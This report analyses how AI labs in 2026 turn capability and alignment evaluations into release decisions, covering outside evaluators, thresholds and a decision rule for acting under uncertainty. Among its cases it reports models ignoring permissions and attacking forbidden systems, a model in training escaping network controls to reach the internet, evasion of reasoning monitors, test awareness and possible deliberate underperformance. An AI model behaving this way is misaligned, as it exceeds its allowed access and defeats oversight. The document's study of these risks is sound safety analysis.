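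The first major published test of outside access was less open than those terms. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public. As a result, much of METR's key evidence is missing from the public version. The review began in August, before Anthropic announced the narrower categories, which may explain the difference. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the omissions more serious.

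In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the companies have not fully delivered the access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. That criticism seems fair, but the arrangement still clearly improves on earlier reviews, because METR can say publicly that Anthropic withheld something and whether the omission affected the conclusion. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact less.

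Access alone also doesn't make a finding repeatable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important as well. If METR and a second evaluator reached different conclusions from interviews and confidential data, outsiders couldn't decide between them. If both had also run a test and kept full records, outsiders could at least trace the disagreement to a difference in harness, budget or scoring.

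Independence is a harder problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic chooses its own evaluators, which concerns experts cited by Reuters. The Accenture partnership also raises a question about independence, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and is investing alongside the company it will examine.

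### Amodei's proposal for a legal duty

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines possible legislation. Three of its five principles concern outside checks: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators at every leading AI company.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises Amodei's proposals. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. They would share sensitive evidence with evaluators or regulators but not necessarily publish it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds itself, and suggests CAISI for the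 role.

He models embedded evaluators on bank supervision. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they report to an authority that can order changes, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish its findings.

Licensing evaluators would help make them independent, but less so if each company could still choose and pay its licensed evaluator, because it might prefer one known for mild reports. thezvi doubts that a law could define risk reports so that an unwilling company couldn't game them, and wants Anthropic to explain how audits would have real force. The power to block a model would give audits some of that force, but Congress has not passed a law granting it.

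A power to block would also raise the standard of evidence. Under Amodei's plan, the government would have to follow a defined administrative process, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would probably contest the decision. The agency would need complete traces, a preserved copy of the model and a test that the company's experts could rerun. It might have to disclose parts of a secret test to defend its decision, so it would need replacement tasks ready for the next model.

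## Turning the result into a release decision

Once the tests and outside checks are finished, people at the company decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. A model that reaches the highest threshold can still be released, and a company can hold back a model for reasons unrelated to thresholds.

### Who decides, and whether a score can bind them

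OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, top leadership can approve or reject this advice, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

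In November 2026, OpenAI described staged reviews in which the main protections change as a model moves from research to employee use and then to release. During research, the main protection is isolation. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, the most advanced models now train without a live internet connection, and staff can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

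Once employees use a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring. Release adds the danger of misuse by very many customers. A high score on a hacking test can therefore lead to tighter isolation at one stage and restricted access at another.

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy gave the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy now relies on published arguments about risk. Since April, Anthropic has also had to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly, but the company still makes the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves the decision to the company's own governance bodies, which review the argument for safety before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level.

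No test score determines whether a model has crossed a threshold at any of the three companies, because their thresholds don't name tests. The frameworks constrain a company more once it has found that a model crossed a threshold, or admitted that it can't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. California's law requires a company to follow its framework, but most of the duties still depend on a finding that the company itself makes.

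### The decisions of 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. OpenAI relied more on judgement than on any score, because a precaution doesn't require proof that the model has the capability. It released the model with cyber safeguards and has strengthened them at each launch since.

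That month Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, though it found its own assessments too subjective. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

Anthropic published a sabotage report anyway, because it had promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The promise was sensible because it is much easier to tell whether a model is clearly better than its predecessor than whether it could replace a junior researcher. It also meant that less depended on the doubtful judgement about replacing a researcher.

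In April, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The decision was a matter of judgement. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no score on a cyber range could have required the restriction. A revision that took effect on 2 April had clarified that Anthropic could still take steps the policy didn't require, such as pausing development. Without a cyberattack threshold, however, the policy would also have allowed Anthropic to release the model widely.

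In early August, OpenAI ran several days of internal evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, consulted expert assessments, and concluded overnight that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day, 7 August. From then on it monitored all use of the model with tools, and it planned to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model too.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Chrome. Astra did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

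Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These discoveries in real software seem to have mattered most, because they come close to the Critical wording. OpenAI's announcement mentions no simulated company network. The Critical wording refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert assessments that OpenAI describes cover only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to use judgement to conclude that Astra could do the same to many others.

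OpenAI launched Astra in September despite the Critical finding because it concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. It restricted access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. In tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, so OpenAI also needed its classifiers, account checks and monitoring.

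GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. OpenAI describes it in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. CNA reports that OpenAI rated it Critical, up from High for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers used it to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. They also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity.

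GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with extra cybersecurity training, so OpenAI had good reason to expect a Critical rating before testing it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. A company that had set its threshold at half of ExploitGym's tasks would have classed the model as below it, even though the model had discovered hundreds of Linux flaws.

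Long interactive tests can also reveal flaws in real products. The industrial security company Dragos put an OpenAI model on a mock power plant network and gave it almost no information. Dragos' chief AI officer said the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers, then found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to protect power equipment. A result like this is more valuable than a score because the software maker can confirm the flaws.

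Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons. It was also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI released outside the company. thezvi doubts that it deserves a Critical rating for biology but isn't confident, partly because the model may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

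| Model and date in 2026 | Decision | What carried it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Treated as High in cybersecurity | Judgement, as a precaution | Release with cyber safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Below the automated research threshold | Judgement | Release, with a sabotage report |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Limited release, with no cyber threshold to apply | Judgement | Access for a restricted group |
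| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August | Critical not ruled out in cybersecurity | Internal evaluations and expert assessments | Slower development, stricter security and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September | Critical in cybersecurity | Flaws found in real software, supported by benchmarks | Release with stronger safeguards and restricted cyber access |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical in cybersecurity | Probably its link to Astra and the flaws it found | Release to vetted customers |
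| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and AI self-improvement | OpenAI's overall assessment | Release with closer monitoring |

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the tests of behaviour

OpenAI also held back a model for a reason other than a capability threshold, so that model isn't in the table. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

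A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it, while an alignment test measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, so reaching that level would not by itself have stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But the two kinds of result are connected, because a tendency to ignore limits is much more dangerous in a model that can break into well-defended systems.

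In an earlier test of this kind, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. GPT-6 Cyber later left a similar forbidden target alone in 99.93% of tests, even without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in normal use. At that rate, it would still attack off-limits systems about 700 times if customers gave it a million comparable tasks.

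A good result on an alignment test is also hard to trust if the model knows it is being tested. In its system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading checks of its written reasoning. OpenAI released the model anyway, with extra monitoring. GPT-6.1 Astra's result is therefore easier to interpret, since the model behaved badly despite any awareness it may have had.

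OpenAI has also stopped work because of an incident outside testing. On 20 September, a model in training got around the network controls and reached the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had used AI agents to probe the services that still connected its training systems to the outside, and the agents had found weaknesses in almost every one.

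### A rule for acting under uncertainty

In most of these cases, the company had to act without knowing for certain what the model could do. Decision theory offers a simple rule for this. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability. If the developer adds safeguards and the model lacks the capability, the developer bears an unnecessary loss, *F*. If the developer omits safeguards and the model has the capability, the world bears the loss from the missed danger, *M*.

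The expected loss from adding safeguards is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected loss from leaving them out is *p* × *M*. Adding them is better when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $10 million and missing a dangerous capability would cost $90 million. The developer should then add safeguards whenever it thinks the probability that the model has the capability is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%.

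Suppose the developer starts with a 20% estimate that the model has the capability, which is odds of 1 to 4, and runs a cyber range. A positive result is six times as likely if the model has the capability as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, that result multiplies the odds by six, giving 6 to 4, or 60%. A negative result is half as likely if the model has the capability, so it halves the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%.

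Both figures are above the 10% threshold, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result. The test is too weak to rule out the capability. At 11%, the expected cost is $10 million without safeguards and about $8.9 million with them.

The ratios in this example imply a test that a less capable model passes about 9% of the time and a capable model about 55% of the time, so a capable model would fail it nearly half the time. If better elicitation raised the 55% to 90% and left the 9% unchanged, a failure would lower the developer's estimate to just under 3%, well below the bar. A developer that wants to rule out a capability can therefore gain more by improving the harness than by repeating a poor test.

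A second failure, on a separate test as good as the original, would lower the estimate to about 6%. This figure holds only if the two tests are independent, so the second needs its own harness.

The starting estimate matters as much as the test:

| Estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Does the result change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 3% | Yes |
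| 20% | 60% | 11% | No, add safeguards either way |
| 50% | 86% | 33% | No, add safeguards either way |

With a 10% bar, this test can change the decision only if the starting estimate is between about 2% and 18%. A developer could base this estimate on the previous model and the trend since. For GPT-6 Cyber, whose parent model was already Critical, the estimate should have been close to 100%, and no single negative result would have justified a lower rating.

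The ratios are harder to estimate, because a developer needs test results from both dangerous and less dangerous models. OpenAI now has some of each, so it could run a new cyber range on Sol, which it rated High, and on its models at the Critical level, and compare their success rates. The ratios would be rough, because the models are few and closely related, but they would be better than guesses.

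The rule also depends on whose costs count. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so restricting them would directly cost it money, but most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. If a company counted only $10 million of the $90 million as its own loss, its bar would rise to 50%, and it would release the model in the example after a negative result.

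Needless safeguards also burden users and the developer. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

A developer needs more than one bar because some safeguards are more burdensome than others. Suppose that failing to add monitoring when a model is dangerous would be 99 times as bad as adding it needlessly. The bar for extra monitoring is then 1%. If halting development needlessly would be as bad as failing to halt it when necessary, the bar for a halt is 50%. At an estimated 11% probability of danger, the developer should monitor the model and restrict access to it but continue development. In August, OpenAI similarly extended monitoring and paused the work that didn't meet its new security standards,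 but didn't stop all work on Astra.

For the worst harms, the bar may be so low that no practical test could bring the estimated risk below it. If missing a danger is 999 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the bar is a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous. A developer who starts with an estimate of 20% would need a test that dangerous models fail only about once in 250 attempts, even if harmless models always failed it. Long interactive tests are far less reliable than that. In such cases, the developer should have basic safeguards in place whatever the test result, and use tests to decide whether it needs stronger ones.

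### What the rule implies for a Civilization score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could outmanoeuvre the defenders of a company network, and someone suggests testing it on Civilization. The developer again starts with a 20% probability that the model has this dangerous ability. An invented but fairly generous assumption is that 60% of models with the ability play the game well, compared with 40% of models without it.

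If the model plays well, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 and the estimate becomes 27%. If it plays badly, the odds fall by a third and the estimate becomes 14%. Both estimates are above the 10% bar, so the result doesn't change the decision.

Playing more games wouldn't improve these figures, because they already assume that the developer knows for certain whether the model plays well. More games can measure that more precisely, but they can't show what playing well implies about attacks on a network. Real results would be worse, because the CivBench games couldn't separate the models, and a game score partly reflects general ability that the developer can measure more cheaply.

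A Civilization score could still change the decision if the starting estimate were between about 7% and 14%, but it would be more sensible to look at how the model lost. If it never checked what its rivals were doing, for example, the developer could build a cyber range in which an attacker has to watch the defenders, to test whether the same weakness appears there. A failure on that range would be direct evidence about how dangerous the model is.

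### Automatic triggers or expert judgement

An automatic trigger obliges a company to act when a model reaches a score set in advance. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends something close to this, in which companies specify risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and are ready to pause if those safeguards aren't in place.

Supporters of automatic triggers worry that commercial pressure will sway expert judgment. A company chooses its trigger before it knows how much money a model could make, but experts give their opinion when the launch date is close and a rival may be ahead. At OpenAI, the people who can overrule the safety advisers also run the business. An automatic trigger leaves them less room to persuade themselves that a strong result doesn't count.

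Those who favour judgement over fixed triggers reply that a trigger is only as reliable as the test it uses. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench would have set off a trigger, but OpenAI had reason to think that leaked answers had contributed to the score. A trigger set at 50% on ExploitGym would have missed GPT-6 Cyber. The best evidence about Astra came from experts who tried it on real software, and a company relying only on fixed triggers might never have asked them to.

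Anthropic's experience in 2024 also supports the defenders. By its own account, the company got better evidence by departing from the letter of its policy. The policy then called for new evaluations every three months, and Anthropic finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It also replaced some placeholder tasks named in the policy with tests it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring it to revise the text first.

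But supporters of fixed rules can cite the same episode. Anthropic could admit to being three days late because the rule set an exact date. If the timing had been left to the company's judgement, nobody could have shown that it was late. Judgement has also failed in the more dangerous direction, as when OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

The supporters can add that a trigger doesn't have to be very accurate. If missing a danger is nine times as bad as applying needless safeguards, a trigger that gives eight false alarms for every real danger it catches is worth having. The defenders can answer that a company that keeps getting false alarms will be tempted to raise the trigger or choose an easier test, and will have a respectable reason to do it.

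Both sides are right about the other's weakness, but wrongly leaving safeguards off is worse than wrongly adding them, so the rules for adding and removing them can differ. Reaching a score set in advance could switch safeguards on automatically. Experts could also switch them on when the score was lower, as they would have needed to do for GPT-6 Cyber under a 50% trigger. To switch them off, the company would have to publish an argument that the result was a false alarm and have outsiders examine it. OpenAI already applies a similar rule on a small scale. Its staff must stop a run after the most severe kind of alert unless they can show that the alert was false.

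Under this arrangement, a company can still decide that a weak argument is good enough. OpenAI says it aspires to safety cases as rigorous as those in industries such as aviation, but acknowledges how hard this will be for AI. Outside evaluators could make it harder for a company to accept a weak argument if they can see how it reached its decision.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. Transluce would then receive information on how OpenAI's alignment evaluations affect its release decisions, which may be the nearest thing to such a check.
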